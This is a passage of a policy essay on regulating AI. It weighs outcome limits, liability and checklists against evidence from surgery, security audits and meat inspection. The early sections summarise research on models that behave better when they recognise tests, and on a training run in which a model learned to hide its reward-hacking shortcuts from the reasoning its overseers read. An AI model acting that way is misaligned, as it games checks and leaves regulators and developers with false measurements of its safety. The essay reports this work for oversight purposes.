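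Recognition matters to a regulator only if it changes behaviour, and here the evidence is mixed. Several findings suggest that it does:

- Anthropic's researchers weakened internal features of Sonnet 4.5 that were active when content looked fake or suspicious. In a talk called *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn explains that the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.
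- *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of ability than when it treated the prompt as a test of safety.
- Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates measured safety.

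On the other side, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In its experiments on cheating, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, though the researchers think some models probably noticed without saying so.

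Whether a model mentions being tested is weak evidence of whether it has noticed the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish tests from real use in the internal activity of six open models, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code slightly differently in tests. When they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a 7% difference in its code remained. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65%.

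Test recognition can make the measured failure rate much lower than the true one. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never fails in those, but fails at rate f in the other tests and in real use. The measured rate is then 0.2f, a fifth of the true rate. To rule out a true rate above one in a million, the developer would need 15 million trials without a failure instead of three million. The developer can correct for this only if it knows what share of tests the model recognises, and more trials don't help if the model recognises them all.

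A model that thinks it is being tested can also look worse, for example if it takes a reckless action because it treats the situation as a simulation. A regulator therefore can't correct for this effect by adding a safety margin in one direction. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. A regulator enforcing a limit on misaligned behaviour would have had no usable measurement to compare against it.

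### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can also damage a measurement unintentionally. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe an example from a Google training run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google was penalising a model for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning the model wrote before its answers as well. The model could therefore lower the penalty by no longer mentioning a shortcut.

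*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

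Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a sharp improvement while the solutions were getting worse. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the total grew in line with the signs of shortcuts in the solutions, the number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that assigned penalties, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although both results come from small-scale training. Google cites the case to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

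An outcome-based rule could lead developers to apply the same pressure deliberately. If a regulator limited the shortcuts that appear in a model's reasoning, a developer might comply by training the model on that measure, and honest staff could mistakenly believe they had fixed the problem. A better rule would count shortcuts in the finished work, where a developer can check them against the task. But this requires a separate test for each kind of shortcut, so developers would again need to know what to look for.

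Written reasoning was never a complete record of how a model reaches its answer. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both and justified each answer. The rate of this rationalisation reached 13% in one production model but was 0.04% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode on, so written reasoning can still be very informative.

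Regulators may have less evidence to work with in future. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute expected. In the same week, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Both findings can be true, and the improvement may be genuine. But a regulator setting a limit on cheating would still have to check that the models behave the same way outside the tests.

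### The comparison with Volkswagen

A product that detects when it is being tested can pass the test and still perform badly in normal use. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that detected official emissions tests from cues such as the movement of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In their study of the case, *The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, a regulation researcher, treat the test as the weak point of a performance standard, because a firm has a reason to do well under test conditions whether or not it does well elsewhere.

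The comparison shows why a good score may not protect anyone, but it is imperfect. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to deceive regulators. Investigators could find it in the code, and courts could punish the people responsible. A model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and the developer may be as misled as the regulator. A law against defeat devices would deter a dishonest company but would do little about a difference its staff didn't know about.

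Cars were also much easier to check. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment in ordinary cars, drove them on public roads, and measured the same gases as the official laboratory. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a nitrogen oxide reading that applies to every use. OpenAI's researchers have tried something like a road test, taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having a new model write a replacement. *EvalDetectBench* found traces of the original model even after replacing the last nine messages, so these conversations still differ from the new model's own.

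### Outcomes that a regulator can measure

Performance standards may still work for narrow uses. Coglianese and Crum give a tumour classifier as an example of single-function AI. A hospital can compare the classifier's results with later biopsies, and a regulator can limit the share of tumours the classifier misses. Food regulators set comparable limits on *Salmonella*, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate. These standards work best when the people who write them can define a failure, check for it afterwards, and tolerate a few failures while they collect data.

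Measuring outcomes in live use also avoids part of the problem with testing. If each order had a 5% chance of being bad and the shops compared every order with the approved list, they would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of finding a bad order on the first day. They could set a limit of zero bad orders and enforce it without knowing what the agent had learned. Measurement in live use therefore suits harms that are frequent, visible and small, but it cannot help with a failure that is disastrous the first time it happens.

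General duties and liability don't require measuring failures in advance. A law can make a developer pay for harm without anyone estimating a failure rate or designing a test, so such a law covers emergent failures from the day it takes effect.

The type of liability affects whether developers have a reason to search for hazards that are not on any list. Under negligence, a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and the developer may avoid liability by showing that nobody could have foreseen the failure. A company that finds a hazard may therefore be in a worse legal position than one that never looked. Under strict liability, a developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution, so it has a reason to search for unlisted hazards. But strict liability may discourage useful products, and it is still necessary to prove who caused the harm.

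### Liability for a catastrophe

Liability deters developers much less when the harm exceeds what they can pay, which lawyers and economists call the judgment-proof problem. If a disaster has probability p and causes harm H, the expected harm to society is p × H, but a developer whose assets A are smaller than H has an expected loss of at most p × A.

Suppose that a system has a one in a thousand chance of causing $500 billion of harm and that its developer has $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer's expected liability is only $50 million. A $100 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying for society, but it would cost the developer more than the expected liability it removed. If the harm killed large numbers of people, money could not compensate them, and the courts might not be working well enough to order payment.

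Lawmakers could narrow this gap by requiring developers to carry insurance, since an insurer with its own money at risk may demand precautions. But an insurer setting a price for a disaster that has never happened faces the same shortage of data as the regulator. Courts could also award extra damages for a small accident that might easily have been much worse. This would warn developers earlier, but only if a small accident comes before a disaster and somebody recognises what it could have become.

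## Trials and audits of checklists in surgery and information security

Measured limits and liability both work poorly against rare AI disasters, so a list of required precautions looks more attractive. The best evidence that such a list can prevent serious harm comes from surgery, where researchers have counted deaths and complications before and after hospitals adopted checklists.

### A checklist in eight hospitals

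The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items are familiar steps that a busy team can forget, such as confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics in the hour before the first cut, and counting the sponges afterwards. A few items require team members to talk to each other, such as when everyone gives their name and role and the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps ahead.

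In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. No hospital needed more than a month to introduce the checklist.

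Staff forgot fewer steps, completing all six that the researchers tracked for 57% of patients after the change, up from 34%. At one lower-income hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. That hospital treated about 9% of the patients in the study but accounted for more than a third of the overall fall in complications. The improvement was still statistically significant when Haynes and colleagues left out any single hospital.

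Forgotten steps can't be the whole explanation, though. One hospital in a high-income country completed all six steps for 94% of its patients before and after adopting the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings may have helped, or staff may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study. It could not rule out the second possibility, although the result held after adjusting for whether an observer was in the room. The study also had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

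### Ontario and Norway

A much larger test came from Ontario, Canada, which required hospitals to report publicly on their use of the checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it at 101 hospitals. Their study covered more than 200,000 operations, making it the largest of the 13 in the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The sample was large enough to rule out a fall in deaths of much more than a fifth, so the checklist did not come close to halving deaths in Ontario.

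A trial in Norway suggests that hospitals in a rich country can benefit from the checklist even if they already take most of the listed steps. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, had five surgical specialties in two hospitals switch to the checklist one after another, in random order. Each specialty served as its own comparison, and the staggered start helped to separate the checklist's effect from other changes over time. Complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been due to chance.

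The paper's headline complication rate after the switch is lower, at 11.5%, because it leaves out the 27% of operations in which staff skipped some or all of the checklist. Together, the two rates imply a complication rate of about 15% in those operations, still well below the 19.9% before the switch. So part of the fall probably had another cause. For one thing, orthopaedic operations, which had relatively few complications, rose from 33% of the total to 55%. When the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist.

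How a hospital introduces the checklist may matter more than the hospital's wealth. In Norway, researchers advised staff in operating rooms, and posters showed how often staff were using the checklist. In the eight-hospital study, researchers visited every site and told a local leader where the hospital was falling short. Ontario's hospitals had to meet a reporting requirement, and critics have questioned how well they introduced the checklist.

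Results from other studies are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British one in which complications after orthopaedic surgery fell from 8.5% to 7.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an American hospital study, infections after bowel surgery halved but infections overall barely changed. In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell by 37% over a period that included the checklist's introduction, with no such trend among patients who did not have surgery. On balance, a carefully introduced checklist probably reduces complications even in well-funded hospitals. The effect on deaths is much less certain, and ordering hospitals to adopt the checklist may achieve little without the training.

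### How the checklist works

The Norwegian data also suggest how the checklist prevents harm. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) looked at three of the five specialties. After the switch, the share of patients given antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and the share kept warm with heated-air blankets rose from 35.3% to 42.4%. The infection rate fell from 7.4% to 3.6%.

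These two changes were too small to explain the whole drop in infections. By the paper's estimates, giving antibiotics before the cut lowered the odds of infection by about 46%, and using the blankets lowered them by about 76%. But fewer than one additional patient in ten received either precaution. Together, the two changes would have reduced infections by about 12%, whereas infections fell by half. Other items on the list, better communication, and differences between the patients may account for the rest.

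Nobody has measured precisely how much communication contributes to the checklist's effect. The Norwegian researchers expected the checklist to improve staff attitudes to safety and found that it did not, though teams reported being better able to handle complex situations. If communication helps, it matters for unlisted failures, because some items are not tied to a particular danger. For example, "the surgeon reviews critical and unexpected steps" requires an expert to do a very short hazard analysis for the individual patient.

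### Ticked boxes in Copenhagen

A completed checklist may be weak evidence of what happened in the operating room. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' electronic records. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, which a nurse ticks off on a computer.

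The records showed 89% of the items (about 25) as complete, but staff had dealt with only 47% (about 13) aloud at the right time. Staff skipped the final check entirely in nine operations, yet the records showed it as done in all but about three. The check before the first cut typically took 42 seconds.

The video figure may make the staff's checking look somewhat worse than it was, because the researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud, and a nurse may have checked some items silently. But the staff had agreed to the filming, so their usual practice may have been worse. The study covers a single operating room and can't show how common such gaps between records and practice are. Still, an inspector relying on these records would have concluded that the staff were using the checklist almost perfectly. Ontario also relied on hospitals' own reports, so similar gaps there could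 be one reason for the weak result.

### Three American security standards

In information security, checklists more often serve auditors than the people doing the work. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) asked what could still go wrong in an organisation that fully complied with a security standard. They studied three American standards for protecting federal tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid. At least three researchers read each standard line by line and recorded every requirement that could leave a weakness. They kept only the problems they all agreed on and graded them by likelihood and severity.

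The audit found 148 problems. Four outside experts, each with experience of one of the standards, rated 49 of them. They rated a problem "confirmed" if they had seen it in practice and "plausible" if they thought it could occur in another organisation.

| Standard | Controls | Problems | High or extremely high risk | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 15 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
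| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Some of the problems were serious. The tax standard did not require technicians to check that a backup was clean before restoring it after an attack, so they could reinstall the attacker's software. The card standard relied on antivirus programs alone to stop malicious software. The grid standard did not require companies to test a software update before installing it on live equipment. The tax standard also made staff change their passwords regularly, which was worse than having no rule because it encourages people to write their passwords down next to their computers.

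The experts accepted 46 of the 49 problems they rated, but Stevens and colleagues deliberately gave them most of the high-risk ones, so that proportion may not apply to the other 99. The study identified weaknesses in the written standards and did not count break-ins. Most of the experts considered those weaknesses less likely to cause trouble than the researchers did. The grid expert, who had helped write the grid standards, confirmed only one problem and explained that other documents in the series cover some of the gaps.

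Few of these weaknesses resemble emergent failures. About half were omitted instructions, and another 24 were ambiguous wording, such as a duty to review access rules after a "significant change" that the standard never defines. Security specialists already knew about dangers such as infected backups. Nearly half of the problems in the tax standard were in a section copied from earlier versions of NIST's general catalog, which NIST had since updated twice. A checklist can therefore fail against known dangers too, and better drafting would fix many of these weaknesses.

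Organisations can also do more than a standard requires. New York City's experts rejected two of the problems because the city already took extra precautions. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu et al., 2022) describes organisations adding their own measures to fill gaps in the mandatory ones. This requires staff who can see the gaps, and many small organisations don't have them.

### The effect of a single control

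A flawed standard may still contain some very effective items. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, is a common example. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it cut the risk of a break-in by about 99% among the business accounts they studied. Microsoft sells such accounts, and customers who turn the feature on may be more careful in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller. But the mechanism is simple, since a thief who has only the password can't log in.

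The control works no matter how the thief got the password, just as the stock agent's access limit works whatever the cause. An auditor can also verify it easily by trying to log in without the code. Many of the items that Stevens and colleagues criticised require someone to review a policy or check a process, and a signature is much weaker evidence that anyone did so properly.

### Memory aids and proof of compliance

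A checklist works well as a memory aid when skilled people use it during the job, while they can still correct a mistake. A nurse who notices that nobody has given the antibiotics can ask for them, and admitting the omission delays the team by a minute. When the same list serves as proof of compliance, an outsider reads it later. An unticked box may then lead to a fine, so people have a reason to tick it whether or not they did the step.

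Fines can also discourage companies from monitoring themselves. Under the payment card standard, auditors had to make extra checks on a company's automated monitoring only if the company had any, so a cautious manager could avoid the checks by not installing it. Grid companies could be fined even for violations they found and reported themselves, and the grid expert believed that this discouraged them from looking. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts the same reaction from a firm that expects to pay for what it discovers.

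Audits also assess an organisation when its security is at its best. A payment card assessor told the researchers that companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people to them full time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and it suffered a major data breach that November.

Compulsory checklists can still be useful. The grid expert had audited companies that did what the standard required and nothing more, and they might have done less without it. But a regulator needs evidence that the people being inspected didn't write, such as the video in Copenhagen or the auditor's own attempt to log in. It could also waive fines for companies that report and fix their own mistakes, as Stevens and colleagues recommend. That would let staff use the list honestly while they work.

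### AI failures that resemble a forgotten step

The surgical evidence applies best to AI failures in which someone knew the right precaution but omitted it. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning is a good example. Checking before each training run that the penalty could not be applied to the reasoning might well have caught the mistake.

Other failures of this kind include giving a coding agent permission to delete a live database, releasing a model without repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning, and rewarding a model on coding tests that it can pass by cheating. Developers now know about all three. A company that checks for them before every release can expect some of the benefit that surgeons get, provided the people running the checks understand them and have the authority to delay the release.

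A company with many teams building AI products could measure that benefit with the Norwegian design, introducing the checklist to one team after another in random order and counting incidents before and after. The method suits frequent, visible failures such as deleted files or unauthorised payments. The company would learn almost nothing about catastrophes, since even a study of more than 4,000 operations could not establish whether the checklist prevented deaths.

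The developers of the game agent that ran past the coin and the model trained on unusual musical tastes had not forgotten a step. A surgical team can usually recognise an omission once somebody mentions it, but no one on the development teams would have known what was missing.

Open-ended items may help in cases that fall between the two. Suppose the shops' checklist includes a question, to be answered before launch, about how live ordering will differ from the old purchasing records. A developer might have no answer, but a buyer in the same meeting could point out that the old records contain only approved suppliers, while the agent will see offers from everyone. The question can bring out what the buyer knows if the buyer is at the meeting and the developers listen.

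## Food safety: what inspection and infection data show

Asking staff how live use will differ from past records gets them to do a small hazard analysis. Since the late 1990s, HACCP rules have required American meat, poultry and fish processors to do a full one for their own plants, and government auditors have checked how well they do it.

### From sight and smell to hazard plans

For most of the twentieth century, government inspectors in American meat plants examined carcasses by looking, touching and smelling, a method known as "poke and sniff". An inspector can find visible dirt this way but not *Salmonella*. Laboratory tests can detect bacteria, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive.

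In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP. The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) phased the rule in, starting with the largest plants in January 1998 and ending with the smallest in January 2000. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most other food, imposed similar requirements on fish processors and later on juice makers.

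The older method, inspecting carcasses one by one, continued alongside HACCP. According to *Meat and Poultry* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, about 3,400 of the roughly 7,500 FSIS inspectors still did this work on slaughter lines, and the rest oversaw HACCP.

### A HACCP plan for cooked ham

The left column of the table lists the seven parts a plan must contain. The right column gives invented details for a plant that cures, cooks, slices and packs ham.

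| Part of the plan | What the ham plant does |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Staff draw a flow chart from delivery to dispatch and list the likely hazards at each step, such as bacteria in the raw pork, too much curing salt, and metal from the slicer |
| Critical control point | They choose cooking as the step that kills bacteria in the pork |
| Critical limit | The centre of each ham must reach 71°C |
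| Monitoring | A worker puts a probe into the thickest ham in each batch and writes down the temperature |
| Corrective action | If the probe shows 66°C, the worker holds the batch and cooks it longer or destroys it. The plant then finds the cause, such as an overloaded oven, and prevents a repeat |
| Verification | A supervisor checks the probe against a second thermometer and reviews the readings |
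| Record keeping | The plant keeps the readings and corrections for inspectors |

The plant chooses its own control points and limits, and can start using the plan without prior approval. Cooking to 71°C is also a general safeguard, because it kills most harmful bacteria, whether or not staff listed them.

But cooking does not protect the ham from contamination afterwards. A dirty slicer can transfer *Listeria*, a bacterium that keeps growing in a refrigerator. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) describes a separate rule that gives makers of ready-to-eat meat three options. They can treat the product after cooking to kill *Listeria* and also add something that suppresses its growth, do only one of these, or rely on cleaning the plant.

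### Less contamination and fewer infections

The early results looked good. Coglianese and Lazer report that the share of USDA samples containing *Salmonella* fell by about 10% to 60% after HACCP began, depending on the product. Infections with the seven kinds of bacteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. The FDA had no comparable figures on bacteria in fish, but found that processors' sanitary practices had improved.

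Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after comparisons do not control for other influences. The infection figure is especially hard to interpret. It covers illness from every kind of food, and GAO notes that nobody knew what share came from meat and poultry. Many small plants adopted HACCP only in 1999 or 2000, so their adoption can't have contributed to any earlier fall. Consumers may also have started cooking meat more thoroughly.

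The *Salmonella* figures are more closely tied to the plants, but they can't separate the effects of two kinds of rule. The 1996 regulations required HACCP plans and also set limits on *Salmonella* in raw meat. A plant may have become cleaner because its staff had analysed the hazards or because its managers were afraid of failing the *Salmonella* test.

FSIS phased in HACCP, which allowed a partial comparison. During 1998, large plants had to follow HACCP and small ones did not, so a fall in contamination at large plants alone would have suggested that the new rules caused it. But large and small plants differ in many other ways, and FSIS, unlike the Norwegian researchers who studied the surgical checklist, did not assign the start dates at random.

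GAO describes a USDA trial of a related change, in which plant staff took over some of the government inspectors' tasks at chicken and hog plants that volunteered. *Test of privatized meat inspection system called inconclusive* (Government Executive, 2002) reports that the auditors found the trial's design could not show whether the new system worked as well as the old one. About 70% of the inspectors and veterinarians they surveyed thought it was as good or somewhat better, but the survey did not measure contamination. Plants that volunteer may also be better run than the rest.

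The 1996 rules as a whole probably made meat cleaner, since contamination fell in every product category that Coglianese and Lazer mention. How much hazard analysis contributed is unknown. The figures stop soon after the last plants joined, so they can't show whether the gains lasted. In 2024 the USDA still considered *Salmonella* illness from poultry serious enough to propose a major new rule.

### Audits of the hazard plans

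In 2000 and 2001, FSIS specialists reviewed the HACCP plans of 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44. The hazard analysis was incomplete at 42 of those plants, and the plan did not adequately identify the critical control points at 35.

According to GAO, FSIS picked these plants because it suspected serious risks. Thirty-one had failed two sets of *Salmonella* tests in a row, and most of the others had produced meat that tested positive for *Listeria* or a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. So the reviews do not show that 94% of all plants had bad plans.

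Random samples from three FSIS districts better represent ordinary plants, and the results were still poor. At about 91% of the sampled plants, the regular inspectors had not recorded that the plan fell short of basic requirements. Many of these faults were missing documents, but some plans omitted likely hazards, which is more serious.

The in-depth reviews found some elementary mistakes. One plant was already testing a product for dangerous bacteria but had not listed bacteria as a likely hazard, so its plan contained nothing to control them. Another named the government's inspection as its own safety measure. Fifteen of the 47 plants had left out the organism that prompted the review, an omission that FSIS's reviewers called "egregious" in one case.

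The regular inspectors often missed such faults. They recorded no HACCP violations at 55% of plants in 2001, which surprised FSIS's own managers. One district official told GAO that no plant is perfect. Since these inspectors could not judge the science in a plan, FSIS began to train specialists who could. By May 2002 it had 32 of the about 500 it might need. Two specialists in a California office covered more than 500 plants, and an official there expected the work to take at least four years.

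Where the specialists did go, their reviews led FSIS to act. In one district they reviewed 59 plants, and FSIS then suspended three, threatened 17 with enforcement and told 24 to reassess their plans within 30 days.

Fish processors received less oversight. Coglianese and Lazer report that the FDA visited each processor about once a year and examined a single product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply.

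### Why a firm might leave out a hazard

Coglianese and Lazer warn that, under planning duties in general, a firm may gain little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot. If the ham plant listed such a hazard, it would have to control it, monitor the control, and keep records that an inspector could read.

Suppose the manager of the ham plant knows that water drips from the ceiling onto the slicer on humid nights, when no inspector is there. A new roof would cost $2 million. If the manager adds the drip to the plan and the company does not pay for the roof, the plan becomes proof that the company knew. If the manager leaves it out, the company faces no consequences until somebody falls ill. The same reasoning could lead someone to falsify a temperature record. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic who argues that firms have little reason not to falsify records, particularly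 if the law does not protect employees who report it.

Concealment can't explain every gap. The 15 plants that omitted the organism behind their review had nothing to hide, because the government already knew about it. GAO suggests that some plants fundamentally misunderstood which hazards the rule covered. Better training could correct that, but it wouldn't help with the manager who has decided to keep quiet about the roof. Finding that hazard takes an employee willing to speak up or a test that doesn't depend on the plan.

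### *Salmonella* limits and the Supreme Beef case

The *Salmonella* performance standards were such a test. They allowed *Salmonella* in no more than 1% of steer carcass samples, for example, and 7.5% of ground beef samples. FSIS based these limits on how common *Salmonella* was nationally rather than on a level it considered safe. Inspectors took one sample per production day until they had a set of 51 to 82, depending on the product. After three failed sets in a row, FSIS would withdraw its inspectors, which stops production because a plant can't legally sell uninspected meat.

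A set of 82 samples gives a fairly good chance of noticing a bad plant. If 3% of a plant's steer carcasses carried *Salmonella*, three times the limit, all 82 samples would be negative only about 8% of the time (0.97⁸²).

Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat, adopted a HACCP plan in June 1998. FSIS then tested its beef against a *Salmonella* limit and found a problem that having a plan had not revealed. That autumn, 47% of the samples contained *Salmonella*, more than six times the limit. In a second set of tests, FSIS found it in 20.8% of samples, although the company's own tests on matching samples found it in 7.5%. Partway through a third set, FSIS warned that the company would fail again and moved to withdraw its inspectors.

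The company sued and won. The federal appeals court reasoned that the law allowed the USDA to regulate conditions inside a plant but not the state of the meat on arrival (Higginbotham, 2001, *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*). Supreme Beef blamed the trimmings it had bought, and the USDA did not dispute this. Inspectors had tested only the finished product, so they couldn't tell how much of the *Salmonella* had come in with the deliveries. The ruling took away the USDA's power to close a plant for exceeding the limit, according to CIDRAP's infectious disease news report *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001).

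The USDA argued that a grinder that buys dirtier meat needs stronger controls. That makes sense for people who eat the beef, since the bacteria cause the same illness whether they came from the supplier or the grinder. But the court correctly found that the test could not separate the grinder's hygiene from the supplier's.

In August 2024, FSIS proposed a different approach for poultry. The rule would have banned the sale of raw chicken and certain turkey products with more than ten *Salmonella* units per gram, or with any detectable amount of the most dangerous types, according to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*. Plants would also have had to take paired samples early and late in slaughter, which would have shown how much contamination each plant removed. The Supreme Beef tests did not include this comparison.

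The proposal drew 7,089 comments, mostly from organised letter-writing campaigns. People disagreed about the legal authority for the limits, the science behind them, and the cost to small growers and processors. FSIS withdrew the whole proposal on 25 April 2025. It mentioned these issues in its notice (Federal Register, 2025) but did not say which was decisive. Instead, FSIS (2025) promised to evaluate whether to update the existing poultry standards. In March 2026 its officials were still discussing how to modernise them with industry and academics (FSIS, *Constituent Update*, 2026). Laboratories can measure *Salmonella* quite cheaply, but the USDA has gone a quarter of a century without an enforceable limit of the kind it wrote in 1996.

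### Boar's Head and the unread pattern

In 2024, *Listeria* in liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, infected 61 people in 19 states. Sixty of them went to hospital, and ten died. The company recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat and closed the plant.

*Listeria* was a familiar hazard, and the plant had to follow HACCP, sanitation rules and the special rule on *Listeria*. That rule offered three options, and the company had chosen to rely on cleaning alone, so the safety of its meat depended on how well staff cleaned the plant every day. FSIS found that they had often cleaned it badly. State inspectors working there on the USDA's behalf had recorded old meat and fat on equipment, broken flooring, and a fan that blew condensation directly onto products.

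*Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* (Beach, 2026) reports violations from at least 2019 and lists nine dates between February and July 2024 on which inspectors found residue on surfaces before the day's work began. A federal assessment in 2022 noted faults that could affect food safety but ended with the words "No follow up visit is necessary", quoted in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?* by Marler, a food-safety lawyer.

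The plant had to restore clean conditions after each violation, but inspectors dealt with the violations one at a time. FSIS concluded that inspectors needed better training and tools to recognise when repeated violations point to a failure of the whole system.

GAO had described almost the same weakness 22 years earlier. It examined 1,180 violation records from 16 plants with frequent problems and counted 559 repeat violations, but inspectors had no consistent criteria for identifying a repeat. Even when FSIS suspended a plant, it usually put the suspension on hold, often on the same day. In the three districts GAO studied, these holds lasted ten months on average, although FSIS recommended no more than 90 days in its guidance.

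Testing at the Jarratt plant also had limits. FSIS took 81 samples there on 24 and 25 July 2024, during the outbreak. All 20 product samples were negative, and the only positive sample came from a pallet jack that workers moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. State officials in Maryland and New York found a strain in liverwurst that genetic sequencing matched to the one that had infected the patients.

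FSIS has responded by repairing its management-based system, partly with a checklist of specific risks and partly with more testing. Inspectors at every ready-to-eat plant now go through a list of *Listeria* risk factors each week, including roof leaks, condensation, cracked floors and new construction. Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS to Roll Out Listeria Environmental Sampling Program Nationwide at RTE Facilities* reports that the agency is expanding a 2026 pilot for testing the plant environment. In October, *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) described a similar expansion in shops.

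The Boar's Head outbreak resulted from neglect and was not an emergent failure. The company, the inspectors and FSIS all knew what *Listeria* could do and had evidence that the plant was dirty. A better hazard analysis might have led the company to add a treatment after cooking, but acting promptly on the existing records could also have prevented the deaths.

### Differences between bacteria and AI failures

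Most food hazards are known organisms, so a reviewer can compare a plant's hazard analysis with an established list. FSIS's reviewers could call the omission of *Salmonella* egregious because the plant had just failed two sets of tests for it. Someone reviewing the shops' plan for the stock agent would have no standard list of failures that includes ignoring whether a supplier is approved.

Food firms also have controls that work against a whole class of hazards for well-understood reasons. Enough heat kills most species of bacteria, however they got into the meat. AI developers have no training step that removes unintended goals as reliably as cooking kills *Salmonella*. Their nearest equivalents are limits on what the system can do, such as a software block on unapproved suppliers.

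Samples are also more informative in food than in AI. *Salmonella* contaminated several percent of some products, so 82 samples could reveal a lot about contamination, whereas ruling out a very rare AI failure can take millions. Bacteria grow the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, unlike a model that detects a test and changes its behaviour. Once people fall ill, sequencing can link patients in 19 states to one plant, but investigators have no comparably standard method for showing that scattered AI failures share a cause.

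The evidence from food safety therefore applies most directly to AI hazards that developers already know about and can test for, such as reward hacking on coding tasks. Regulators could expect that requiring developers to plan for these hazards would help. They could also expect incomplete plans, inspectors who can't judge them, and warnings that nobody connects to one another.

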